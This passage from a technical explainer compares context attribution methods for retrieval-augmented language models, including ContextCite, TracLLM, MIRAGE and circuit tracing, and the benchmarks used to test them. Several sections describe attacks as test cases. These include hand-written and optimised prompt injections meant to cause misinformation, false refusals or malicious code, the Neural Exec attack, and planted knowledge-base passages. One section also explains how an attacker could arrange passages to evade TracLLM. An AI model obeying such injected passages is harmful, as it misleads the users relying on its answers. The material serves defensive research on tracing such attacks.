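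The ContextCite paper also tests whether attribution can help detect false answers. Llama-3-8B was given only the sources that ContextCite had ranked highest for an answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model was much better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones this way than when it reread the entire context. If the sources behind an answer do not support it, the model may have misread them.

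### The test with injected instructions

In the paper's best-known result, ContextCite ranked an injected instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This figure combines three rather different tests, each with one injection in the context.

For the first, Cohen-Wang and colleagues wrote 20 attacks on Phi-3-mini by hand. They took Wikipedia articles, wrote a question for each, and inserted a sentence meant to change the reply. The attacks were meant to produce misinformation, false refusals, malicious code or a switch of language, among other things. In one case, they added an instruction to discuss transformer neural networks to an article on a Transformers comic book.

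For the next attack, the researchers put a 20-character placeholder at a random point in an article and used an optimisation algorithm to search for characters that would make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise it. They kept the 22 attempts that worked, out of about 1,000. The last test used Neural Exec, a published attack that wraps the attacker's message in a fixed string of optimised text. It succeeded against Llama-3-8B in 91 of 100 cases.

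| Attack | Model | Cases | Injection ranked first | Injection in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Optimised for each article | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Neural Exec | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 99% | 100% |

Neither attack on Phi-3-mini reached 95%. The pooled result does, but only because more than two thirds of the cases come from Neural Exec.

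In one failure, a handwritten instruction told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The instruction changed only a few words of the reply, and the rest drew on the genuine article, so it is not surprising that a genuine sentence scored higher. In another failure, the model refused to summarise an article on Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a genuine sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the optimised text was absent, so this attribution was probably right, although it was scored as wrong.

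Every context in these tests had one injection, and most of the attacks had visibly taken over the reply. The injection was therefore a sole cause with a large effect, which is the easiest case for any method based on ablation, and leave-one-out might have done as well. The procedure also ranks some sentence first in every context, even one without an injection, so an investigator can use it to decide where to look for an attack but not to determine whether there was one.

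### How scores depend on the number and draw of ablations

ContextCite's scores depend on its random draw of ablations, while leave-one-out gives the same scores every time, apart from rounding. In the either-is-enough example, the linear model's errors of 1.61 behave like noise. In a context with a few other passages, a rough calculation puts the typical random error in each weight at about 0.6 with 32 ablations and 0.2 with 256. Weights of 3.4 would stand out with either number, but an irrelevant passage could easily score 0.5 with 32 ablations. Repeating the procedure with fresh draws shows which scores are stable.

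The danger grows with the number of copies. Suppose that any one of m passages raises the probability of the false answer from 0.02 to 0.94, and that further copies add nothing. The answer becomes improbable only when an ablation removes all m, which happens on average once in 2ᵐ draws. Each copy's expected weight is 6.64 / 2ᵐ⁻¹.

| Interchangeable passages | Weight of each | Chance that none of 32 ablations removes them all | Chance that none of 256 does |
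|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.32 | 0.01% | almost none |
| 3 | 1.66 | 1.4% | almost none |
| 4 | 0.83 | 13% | almost none |
| 6 | 0.21 | 60% | 1.8% |

With six copies and 32 ablations, the answer would more often than not stay probable in all 32, and every weight would be close to zero. As with leave-one-out, the investigator would see no sign that the context mattered. Even with unlimited ablations, each copy would get a weight of only 0.21, so a passage that produces the false answer by itself could rank below one with a modest effect of its own. Yuan and colleagues also saw credit split among repeated facts.

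More ablations also take more computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that 32 ablations take 32 times as much as generating the answer, although they can all run in parallel. ContextCite takes less computation than leave-one-out only when the context has more passages than the number of ablations. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) timed both methods on documents that averaged about 37 units of text. Their own method reads its scores from the model's attention with almost no extra computation. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long, and ContextCite with 128 ablations took 68 to 88 times as long. They used models that choose from fixed options and graded the methods on finding evidence that people had marked, so their accuracy results do not show which method best finds what caused the model's answer.

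### Choosing the removals as results come in

Random removal wastes many ablations on passages that already look irrelevant. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use the results of earlier ablations to choose each new one. In a bandit problem, a player has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while still trying to win. Here each passage is a machine, and the reward for a subset of passages is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the original answer's tokens when given only that subset.

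The method maintains a probability distribution that captures its estimate of each passage's weight and the uncertainty in that estimate. In each round, it samples a set of weights from the distribution, queries the model with only the passages whose sampled weight is positive, and updates the distribution. Passages with uncertain weights move in and out of the context between rounds, while clearly useful ones mostly stay in.

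Pan and colleagues compared the method with ContextCite and with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, on 10,000 examples from each of the three datasets used in 2024. They report that the method needs up to 30% fewer model queries for the same or better quality. The table gives their results on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. Each score measures how similar the answer remains after the top-ranked sentence is removed, so lower is better.

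| Method | 20 queries | 40 queries | 60 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0.525 | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| ContextCite | 0.605 | 0.601 | 0.598 |
| SHAP | 0.668 | 0.562 | 0.527 |

Pan and colleagues suggest that ContextCite does worse because LASSO needs more samples. That doesn't fit the results very well, because tripling the queries helped SHAP a great deal and ContextCite hardly at all. The set-up may partly explain ContextCite's worse performance, since it ran with its official code, which uses the model's full output scores, while the other two methods used only token log-probabilities. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can settle on a poor solution, and that SHAP and ContextCite may do better when the budget is large.

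Redundant passages could be a particular problem for the bandit. Once two interchangeable passages both look useful, later rounds will tend to keep both, so the program will seldom test removing both at once. Pan and colleagues argue that a matrix the algorithm maintains captures such relationships. But the algorithm updates this matrix using only the list of passages kept in each round, not the model's response, so the matrix can reflect interchangeability only indirectly.

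### Letting the surrogate model combine passages

Neither more ablations nor better-chosen ones can cure the error of 1.61, because it comes from the linear form. A term for the two passages together removes it. With a and b equal to 1 when the passage is present and 0 when it is absent, the either-is-enough example becomes

log-odds = −3.89 + 6.64a + 6.64b − 6.45ab

and the fit is exact. The negative last term means that the second passage adds little once the first is there. In the both-needed example its coefficient is +4.19, because the passages do far more together than apart. The sign therefore gives the investigator the distinction that the plain weights lose.

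The number of combinations makes this difficult. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs and far more groups of three or more. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that when a group of passages has a strong joint effect, its smaller subgroups usually have one too. It fits a set of decision trees to the random ablations, since trees are good at learning such nested patterns, and then extracts the most important combinations from the trees.

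They compared their method with LASSO on four tasks, one of which used HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences and Llama-3.1-8B. Their method predicted the effects of new ablations about 15% to 25% better on average. As the number of ablations grew, LASSO's accuracy levelled off while their method's kept improving, as one would expect if joint effects matter in real contexts. *SPEX* (2025), the predecessor of this method, identified three human-marked sentences out of 128 as the most important three-way combination, which resembles the both-needed case.

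These methods need far more queries than ContextCite. For the HotpotQA contexts, Butler and colleagues used about 770 to 7,200 ablations per answer. An investigator might accept that for one serious incident, but it is too slow for routine checks. It would take fewer queries to run ContextCite first and then test every combination of the few highest-scoring passages, which requires only 32 ablations for five passages. That fails if there are so many copies that none of them reaches the top five.

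### ContextCite in a study of generative search

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, needed attribution scores because their search system answers a question several times from different documents and has to track which documents it has already used. They tested several ways of measuring this, including ContextCite and leave-one-out, on pools of documents where they knew which ones contained the answers.

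Part of the test shows why relevance to the question is a poor substitute for ablation. Standard relevance measures identified the documents containing the answer almost perfectly when the other documents in a pool of 24 came from unrelated searches. But a real retriever returns documents from the same search, including some that don't contain the answer. When the other documents were of this kind, in pools of three, the relevance measures scored 0.44 and 0.48, about the same as random guessing (0.5), while leave-one-out scored 0.88.

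Liu, Wang and colleagues then added documents that repeated the answers, and measured what share of the designed answers the top-ranked documents together contained. A random ranking covered about 65%, ContextCite 75% and leave-one-out 79%. This seems to contradict the worked example, in which leave-one-out fails on redundant passages and ContextCite succeeds.

The measure explains at least part of the difference. A method gets full marks if it places one copy of each answer near the top, even if it misses the others. Only the order of the scores counts, not their size. In the worked example, leave-one-out gives the policy page and the forum post 0.01 each, which would still rank them above a passage that scored exactly zero. Leave-one-out has no sampling noise, so it can preserve such small differences, whereas ContextCite's random errors can obscure them. Tracing a false answer is harder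 than ranking, because it requires finding every copy and deciding whether a score of 0.01 means anything.

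## TracLLM: Shapley values and a search over groups of passages

Leave-one-out measures what a passage adds when every other passage is present. The opposite test gives the model only one passage and the question, then computes the probability of the original answer. This probability, p(R | sᵢ, Q), is the passage's single-passage score. It takes one forward pass per passage, and each pass is short because the other passages are left out.

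In the shop example, if either the outdated policy page or the forum post is enough to produce the false "90 days", each has a single-passage score of 0.94, compared with 0.02 for an empty context. The single-passage score therefore identifies redundant passages that leave-one-out misses. If the model needs both passages, each scores only 0.05, but leave-one-out finds them. An investigator doesn't know beforehand which case applies, so they need a score that works for both.

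### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a team of players earns together. Here the passages are the players, and the answer's probability is what they earn. When passages are added one at a time to an empty context, each passage's marginal effect is how much it raises that probability. Its Shapley value is the average of its marginal effects over every possible order of adding the passages.

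Two passages can be added in only two orders. In the either-is-enough example, A raises the probability by 0.92 if it comes first (from 0.02 to 0.94) and by 0.01 if it comes second (from 0.94 to 0.95), which averages 0.465. In the both-needed example, A's effects are 0.03 and 0.85, which average 0.44. B has the same value as A in each example.

| Score of each passage | Either is enough | Both needed |
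|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Single-passage | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value | 0.465 | 0.44 |
| Sum of the two Shapley values | 0.93 | 0.88 |

The Shapley value is well above zero in both examples, but the investigator can't use it to distinguish them. The investigator still needs leave-one-out to learn whether deleting one passage would stop the false answer.

For n passages, let v(S) be the probability of the answer when the context is the set S. Then

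φ(sᵢ) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with sᵢ) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out sᵢ, and |S| is the number of passages in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in S come before sᵢ.

Shapley values have four properties, and *MaxShapley* notes that no other scoring rule has them all. The values add up to the total effect of the context, v(C) − v(∅). Two passages that always have the same effect get the same value, and a passage that never has an effect gets zero. The fourth property is additivity, which means that if one adds two value functions together, their Shapley values add too. This holds however strongly the passages interact. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, seem to be mistaken when they state that the four properties generally fail for retrieved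 documents because the documents interact. They take additivity to mean that two groups of documents together are worth the sum of their separate values, which is a claim about the model. The two shop passages interact strongly, and their Shapley values still add up to the total.

Shapley values also shrink more slowly than ContextCite's weights as the number of copies grows. If any one of m passages is enough to produce the answer, each comes before the other copies in 1/m of the orders in which passages can be added, so it gets 1/m of the effect. ContextCite gives it 1/2ᵐ⁻¹. With six copies, each passage gets 17% of the effect under Shapley values and 3% under ContextCite.

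### Why exact values are unaffordable

The formula needs the answer's probability for every possible subset of the passages. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets, and 50 have more than 10¹⁵.

Nematov and colleagues computed exact Shapley values for contexts of ten documents and used them to judge methods that need less computation. For 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they searched exhaustively for the two, three, four or five documents that lowered the answer's log-probability most when removed together. Depending on the model and the number of documents, 70–80% of the documents with the highest Shapley values were in that set, compared with 52–62% for leave-one-out. Even exact values miss some of the set, probably because they score each document separately, while the effect of removing a group depends on how its documents combine. KernelSHAP, which estimates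 Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to sampled subsets, reached 71–79% with only 64 subsets. ContextCite did about as well.

A more direct approximation averages over a few random orders. Each order takes about one forward pass per passage, so 20 orders of 200 passages take about 4,000 passes. The estimates are noisy. In the both-needed example, A's marginal effect is either 0.03 or 0.85 depending on the order, so the typical error is 0.18 with five random orders and 0.09 with 20. Redundancy makes this worse, because in each order nearly all the credit goes to whichever copy comes first. With five copies and five orders, there is a 96% chance that at least one copy gets almost nothing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with KernelSHAP, where estimates from different random seeds can be only weakly correlated unless the number of samples is large.

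### The search

TracLLM reduces the cost by scoring groups of passages. The investigator chooses K, the number of passages to return, and the program then works as follows:

1. Split the context in half, then split the halves, until there are more than K groups.
2. Score each group as if it were a single passage.
3. Keep the K groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2, stopping when every group kept is a single passage.

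With 200 passages and K = 5, the first round scores eight groups of 25. The program keeps five groups and splits them into ten groups of 12 or 13. After at most six rounds of scoring, it is left with five single passages. With 20 random orders per round, this takes up to 1,160 forward passes, compared with 4,000 for sampling the passages directly. The input also gets shorter as the program discards passages, so the model processes about a ninth as much text in total.

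With T random orders, the number of queries grows in proportion to K × T × log n for TracLLM and T × n for plain sampling. Doubling the context to 400 passages adds one round to TracLLM's search. The amount of text the model processes grows with n for TracLLM, because the first round covers the whole context, and with n² for plain sampling. TracLLM is still slow, taking hundreds of seconds per answer according to *AttnTrace* (2025).

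TracLLM scores the remaining groups together, so it can find passages that work only in combination. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one planted passage gives Bob's favorite phrase as "Pwned!" and another is an instruction to output Bob's favorite phrase. Neither has much effect alone. If they fall into different groups, each group has a large marginal effect in the orders where the other is added first, so both are likely to be kept.

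Searching by splitting and discarding is an older idea. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, used it to find which parts of an image led a classifier to its decision. Their program splits the image into quarters, computes exact Shapley values for them from 16 model evaluations, and then searches only the quarters that score above a threshold. It keeps every relevant region, however many there are, whereas TracLLM always keeps K. But when it searches within a quarter, it masks the rest of the image. If a decision needed two details in different quarters, the program would keep both quarters at first and then find nothing relevant in either.

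### Two additions, and what they cost

Wang and colleagues' first change to TracLLM's scoring was to average only the largest 20% of a group's marginal effects. They argue that most orders reveal little about a passage that needs a partner, as in the question of whether Alice or Charlie is taller, and that the orders in which it comes before its partner dilute the average. In the shop example, the change raises each passage's score from 0.465 to 0.92 when either passage is enough, and from 0.44 to 0.85 when both are needed. It also keeps copies from diluting each other's scores. With up to five interchangeable passages, each comes before the others in at least 20% of all possible orders, so each keeps its full score. In one of their tests, the change raised precision from 0.78 to 0.90.

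However, averaging only the largest effects favours passages whose effects vary a lot. Suppose a passage raises the probability by 0.1 in half the orders and lowers it by 0.1 in the rest. Its Shapley value is zero, but the average of its largest effects is 0.1. The number of orders also matters. Wang and colleagues used 20 orders, so they averaged the four largest effects. The settings shown on the TracLLM toolkit's PyPI page use five orders, so the largest 20% is a single effect, and one unusual order can decide the score.

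The other change combines three scoring methods. TracLLM runs the search separately with single-passage scores, leave-one-out scores and the modified Shapley values. A passage that a run does not return gets zero for that run. Wang and colleagues double the leave-one-out scores because they are on a different scale from the others, then use the highest of a passage's three scores as its final score. Combining the methods makes sense for an investigator who doesn't know which pattern is present, since each method covers cases that another misses.

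However, TracLLM's final scores do not add up to the context's total effect, as Shapley values do. Applied directly to the two shop passages, the procedure gives each a score of 0.94 when either is enough and 1.70 when both are needed. The second score is too high to be a probability, and the two passages' scores add up to 3.40 when the total effect is 0.88. If Shapley values add up to almost nothing, the context did little to produce the answer, but the sum of TracLLM's scores does not provide this check. The scores can be high even when the context did nothing, because the single-passage score does not subtract the probability of the answer with an empty context. If the model would give the answer from memory with a probability of 0.6, an irrelevant passage would score about 0.6.

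How much this matters depends on the purpose. An operator deciding which passages to inspect mainly needs a ranking. Fair division can even mislead the operator, because assigning two passages half the responsibility each suggests that deleting one would solve half the problem. A search company that wants to pay publishers for their contributions needs shares that add up to the total. *MaxShapley* is meant for that use, and it keeps fair division by changing how a set of sources is valued. A language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set is the sum of its highest ratings on each point. If the policy page supports "90 days" with a rating of 1.0 and the forum post with 0.8, they split the first 0.8 equally and the page gets the remaining 0.2, for shares of 0.6 and 0.4.

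With this value function, a program can compute exact Shapley values by sorting the ratings. In tests with six sources per question, the whole method used less than 6% of the tokens needed for brute-force calculation. But it never removes a source to see what the search model would do without it. Its shares are therefore corroborative, and a source could get a large share without having influenced the model.

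### The guarantee

Wang and colleagues proved that TracLLM finds every responsible passage in the two idealised cases defined earlier, the unanimity game and the existence game. Let f(U) be the answer that the model writes when its context is the set of passages U, and let T* be the set of responsible passages. The guarantee requires one of these conditions to hold for every U:

- Unanimity: f(U) = R exactly when T* ⊆ U, meaning that all of the responsible passages are present.
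- Existence: f(U) = R exactly when T* ∩ U ≠ ∅, meaning that at least one of them is present.

If K ≥ |T*|, the K passages returned include all of T*. The proof uses exact Shapley values, with v(U) equal to 1 if the model writes exactly R and 0 otherwise.

A group with no responsible passage never changes the answer, so its Shapley value is zero. A group with at least one has a positive value, because in the existence game it produces the answer when it comes first in the order, and in the unanimity game it completes the set when it comes last. There can be at most |T*| such groups, and the program keeps K groups, so it never discards any of them. The same argument applies in every round until only single passages remain.

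Sampling weakens this. In an existence game with five responsible groups, a responsible group scores zero if it doesn't come before the other four in at least one of the 20 random orders. The chance of this happening to at least one of the five is about 6% per round.

The guarantee is also limited evidence for the value of the search, because simpler scores identify the responsible passages in both kinds of case it covers. In an existence game, every responsible passage produces the answer by itself and no other passage does, so single-passage scores identify the whole set. In a unanimity game, removing any responsible passage prevents the answer, so leave-one-out scores identify the whole set. An investigator could compute both scores for each passage and take the higher one, using about 2n queries and no Shapley values. Any advantage of Shapley values must therefore come from cases that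 meet neither condition, which the guarantee does not cover.

### How far real answers meet the conditions

Both conditions require the model to write exactly R, so a small difference in wording can make them fail. Nematov and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about a fictional town's traditional greeting, which two documents described in different words. The model copied the wording of whichever document came first, and that document received the higher score. The score measures the probability of that exact wording, so what Nematov and colleagues call position bias may correctly show which document the model copied. Under the strict definition, the first document could be the only responsible one, even though either was enough to establish the greeting.

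Joint causes are also less clear-cut than in the unanimity game. In another fictional example from Nematov and colleagues, one document names a planet's most popular actor and a second gives that actor's salary. If neither document helped the model answer the salary question without the other, the two would have equal Shapley values. Over 20 questions of this kind, the document containing the final answer scored much higher on average in all three models tested. The researchers conclude that the methods undervalue the other document. More likely, the salary document alone already makes the answer fairly probable, since it contains the figure.

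Wang and colleagues' test of a two-part attack supports the same conclusion. One planted passage attributes a false claim to an entertainment magazine, and the other tells the model to answer from the magazine. Scoring each passage on its own found 36% of the planted passages, compared with 91% for TracLLM and about 10% expected from picking five of the 50 retrieved passages at random. Single-passage scores should be useless if the model needs both planted passages.

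The conditions also require the false answer to disappear when no responsible passage is present. But in three sets of questions answered from a knowledge base, the attacker's chosen answer appeared 5%, 9% and 17% of the time with no planted passage. In an existence game, a responsible passage produces the answer whatever else is in the context. Yet with three planted passages per question in the same knowledge bases, the false answer appeared only 39% to 68% of the time. Some planted passages may not have been retrieved, but genuine passages and the model's memory probably outweighed others that were. Neither definition accounts for a genuine passage that makes the false answer less likely.

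TracLLM can also miss passages when one passage, X, is enough to produce the answer by itself and two others, Y and Z, are enough together. Exact Shapley values for the individual passages would be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so all three would stand out. But if X and Y start in the same group, that group produces the answer alone, and adding Z's group never changes the answer. Z's group therefore scores zero, like an irrelevant group, and is kept only by chance. If TracLLM discards it, Y no longer has any effect on the answer, and the search can find only X. The operator could then delete X and still get the false answer from Y and Z. Wang and colleagues argue that their guarantee makes it hard for an attacker to plant effective passages that escape TracLLM, but an attacker could arrange passages this way on purpose.

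An attacker can also plant more than K passages, and the investigator can't know the number beforehand. If the passages are interchangeable copies, the program returns some of them and misses the others. The search does worse when the answer depends on all of the passages together. Once the program discards a group containing one of them, the rest can no longer produce the answer, so every remaining group scores zero and the final choice is arbitrary.

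To handle extra copies, Wang and colleagues suggest deleting the K passages found, generating a new answer, and repeating the search as long as the false answer comes back. With ten planted instructions and K = 5, this took 2.11 runs on average. Repeating the search would also help with the mixed pattern, because once X is deleted, Y and Z are jointly necessary and a second search can find them.

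## Gradient scores: MIRAGE and circuit tracing

Ablation runs the model separately for each reduced context. Gradient methods leave the context whole and estimate how sensitive the answer is to each part of it. They are much faster because one calculation covers every token, but sensitivity to a small change is not the same as the effect of removing a passage.

### From a gradient to a passage score

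A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, and does its later calculations on these vectors. If increasing one of those numbers by 0.001 raises the answer's log-probability by 0.002, the slope for that number is 2. A token's gradient is the list of such slopes, one for each number in its embedding. A single backward pass computes the slopes for every token in the context, so there is no need to change the numbers one at a time.

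To turn slopes into a passage score, Wang and colleagues add up their absolute values for each token and then add up the tokens:

score(sᵢ) = Σ ‖∇ₜ log p(R | C, Q)‖₁

where the sum runs over the tokens t in passage sᵢ, ∇ₜ is the gradient for token t, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. They used the probability instead of its logarithm, but this only multiplies every slope by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

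Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect, so a passage with the correct return policy, which makes "90 days" less likely, can score as high as the outdated page. The sum also favours long passages, since 100 tokens at 0.02 each outscore 20 tokens at 0.08. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a 2026 survey of interpretability methods, includes an alternative that keeps the direction by multiplying each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adding up the products. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) calls this a first-order approximation, meaning it assumes the slope stays constant however far the embedding moves.

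### Why a small change differs from removal

The slope usually changes as a passage fades out. Suppose the outdated policy page is the only passage in the context, and the probability p of "90 days" is 0.94 with it and 0.02 without it. If the log-odds fall at a steady rate from 2.75 to −3.89 as the page fades out, the slope of the log-probability is 6.64 × (1 − p), which is only 0.40 when the page is fully present. Removing the page lowers the log-probability by 3.85, nearly ten times as much. The slope is small at the start because p is already so close to 1 that weakening the page slightly barely changes it. *GrAInS* (2025) lists this problem, called saturation, as a weakness of plain gradients, along with instability.

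The table shows passage A's scores from the same fading in the two-passage examples, calculated with the log-odds formulas that include a term for the pair.

| | A is the only passage | Either is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope with the full context | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Fall in log-probability when A is removed | 3.85 | 0.01 | 2.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.85 | 1.93 | 1.90 |

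When either passage is enough, the slope and the leave-one-out score are both near zero because the answer barely depends on A when B is present. Gradients therefore don't solve the redundancy problem. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions and may not follow this simple pattern. A sum of absolute slopes can be large even if removing the passage would change nothing.

*Integrated gradients*, in the last row, measures the slope at many points between a baseline, such as a context of blank embeddings, and the real context, then multiplies the average slope by the distance moved. The scores add up to the difference between the baseline and the real context, and in both two-passage examples, A and B split that difference equally. This resembles the Shapley value, and *Matryoshka attribution* says integrated gradients extends the Shapley value to continuous inputs. It also has the same limitation,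 because a reader can't tell from the scores 1.93 and 1.90 whether deleting one passage would stop the false answer. Each point on the path needs its own backward pass.

### How MIRAGE works

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built gradients into a method called MIRAGE. It first finds the words in the answer that depend on the context, then traces only those words to passages:

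1. For each answer token, compute the model's probabilities for the next token with the context and without it, keeping the question and the earlier part of the answer the same.
2. Measure how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and select the tokens with large differences.
3. For each selected token y, find the token y′ that the model would have written there without the context.
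4. Score every context token j by ‖∇ⱼ (p(y) − p(y′))‖₂, the length of the gradient of the difference between the two probabilities. Both probabilities are computed with the context present.
5. Keep the highest-scoring context tokens, either the top three or the top 5%, and cite the documents that contain them.

If the shop's assistant writes "You have 90 days to return your purchase", most of the sentence would be likely with any context, so the first two steps should select "90". If the model would otherwise have written "30", the gradient shows which context tokens affect the choice between 90 and 30. That choice is closer to the investigator's question than the probability of the whole sentence is.

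The first two steps also prevent copies from hiding each other's influence, because they compare the full context with no context. Copies may still hide each other's influence in the fourth step, which measures slopes only at the full context.

In step 2, MIRAGE by default selects tokens whose difference is more than one standard deviation above the average for that answer. Because this threshold is relative, an answer that came entirely from the model's memory could still have a few tokens above it. Qi and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which they chose using human-labelled examples.

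### The 2024 tests of MIRAGE

The first test used XOR-AttriQA, a set of short factual questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. People had marked whether each retrieved document supported the answer. The original order of the documents was lost, so Qi and colleagues shuffled them up to 200 times until the model gave the recorded answer again. This worked for 1,144 of the 4,720 test examples.

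With the top 5% of context tokens, MIRAGE agreed with the human labels 83.4% of the time using the default threshold and 86.7% using the fixed one. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, agreed 84.2% of the time when Google Translate first put everything into English, and 68.0% without translation. MIRAGE did about as well without a second large model. However, the annotators judged whether the documents supported the answer (corroborative attribution), so their labels can't show whether MIRAGE found the documents that caused the answer. Qi and colleagues say they were not trying to establish which method is most faithful to the model.

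The second test compared MIRAGE with self-citation, in which a prompt tells the model to cite its sources as it writes. The questions came from ELI5, a collection of Reddit requests for simple explanations, and each question had five retrieved documents. Qi and colleagues removed the citations from the models' answers and used MIRAGE to attribute the same text. The table shows MIRAGE's results with the top 5% of context tokens.

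| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr β 7B | Self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr β 7B | MIRAGE | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MIRAGE | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE's main advantage was recall. The two models left 54.5% and 62.4% of their sentences without a citation, and these sentences scored zero. Both models were small and not specially trained to cite, so the comparison is weak evidence about self-citation by 2026 models.

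ELI5 had no human labels, so the entailment model determined which citations counted as correct. In one example, Zephyr was asked why a library book's bar code sets off an alarm, and it wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. A retrieved document about home security systems said only that the code stops the siren afterwards. Self-citation and the entailment model both credited that document, while MIRAGE credited none. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document does not support the sentence. But Zephyr may have based the sentence on a misreading of the document, as in the Obama example. Removing the document and recomputing the sentence's probability would have helped to show whether it did.

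In another case, MIRAGE credited a document that did not support the answer. Zephyr attributed a claim about airline overbooking to "Science ABC", a website named in the titles of two retrieved documents. MIRAGE cited both, although only one contained the claim. The other had apparently made only the website's name more likely, but MIRAGE combines its token scores into citations for the whole sentence, so influence on those two words looks like influence on the claim. An investigator should therefore check which words a passage received credit for. The case also shows that MIRAGE can credit two sources of the same words, even though its gradients might have been small for both.

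### Circuit tracing

MIRAGE links context tokens to answer tokens but doesn't show what happens inside the model. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses circuit tracing to map the steps between the two sets of tokens.

Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. Circuit tracing replaces these blocks with *transcoders*, networks trained to imitate them using a small number of active units that are easier to interpret. It also freezes the attention weights at their values from the original run. The remaining calculation is linear in the units' activity, so the slope no longer depends on the size of the change, and the contributions to a chosen output token can be added up. However, the graph describes only a simplified copy of the model, and it can't show how a passage changed the frozen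 attention weights.

Guo and colleagues added up the contributions by token to make a graph for each answer. Each node is a token at a particular layer, and each link shows how strongly one node influences another. They built graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama-3 8B on each of three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

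Graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more links per node and fewer groups of unconnected nodes. Influence was spread across many nodes, while in incorrect answers it tended to concentrate on a few. Correct answers also used the middle layers more, and incorrect ones the early layers. The structural differences also appeared in Qwen-3 8B. Guo and colleagues interpret them as a sign that correct answers come from combining evidence in several steps and incorrect ones from matching surface patterns. But they do not report controlling for question difficulty or answer length, either of which could affect the shape of a graph.

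They then gave Llama-3 8B 667 questions with a mix of useful and distracting passages. More of the influence ran between the words of the question when the model answered correctly, while more ran straight from the question to answer words that matched the retrieved text when it answered incorrectly. To test whether these patterns affected accuracy, they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the retrieved text in the early layers. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the generated words. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This is better evidence than the graphs alone because it changes the suspected cause, but they made all three adjustments together, so the test does not show which one helped.

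The study treats all the retrieved text as one region, so its results show the type of failure but not which passage was responsible. Guo and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a graph whether an answer was correct. On average, it was about 11.5% more accurate than asking the model to judge its own answer. Such a classifier could flag an answer for investigation but not identify which document to inspect. One could add up the influence of each passage's tokens in the graph, but they did not test whether this finds the cause.

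### The access these methods need

Ablation needs only the probability of a given answer under different contexts. Gradient methods need the model's weights, so an outsider can't apply them to a closed model. Circuit tracing also needs transcoders trained for the specific model being traced.

An investigator could feed a closed model's answer to an open stand-in model and compute gradients there. Qi and colleagues warn that this would probably make the attribution less valid, because the stand-in would not naturally have written that answer, but they suggest testing whether a smaller model could do the calculation for a larger one. MIRAGE takes two forward passes plus one backward pass for each selected answer token, so the computation it requires grows with model size, context length and the number of context-dependent words.

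### Newer methods for long contexts

Wang and colleagues found that plain gradients identified few of the planted passages in their tests, and they suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts. Several later methods improve on plain gradients, but not all address this problem. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings, but the tests used word prediction and translation rather than long retrieved contexts. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, which measure how the gradients change, but according to the paper it scales poorly to long inputs. Splitting a 2,048-token input into overlapping windows nearly halved the running time, with some loss of accuracy. Splitting could also separate two passages that affect the answer only in combination.

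Long answers are also harder to trace to the input, because many current models write out their reasoning first and the final answer depends most directly on that reasoning. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested AttnLRP, a method that passes credit backwards through the model using modified gradient rules. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of the important input tokens that AttnLRP ranked in its top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%. They also report that integrated gradients can take over 10 hours to explain an output of 5,000 tokens.

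Their own method, FlashTrace, estimates how much of each token's vector passes into later ones, without using gradients. It handles a whole span of output at once, then traces the important reasoning back to the input. It took under 20 seconds for 5,000 tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, also trace credit back through the generated text, and report average improvements of up to 40% in how well the scores match the model's behaviour.

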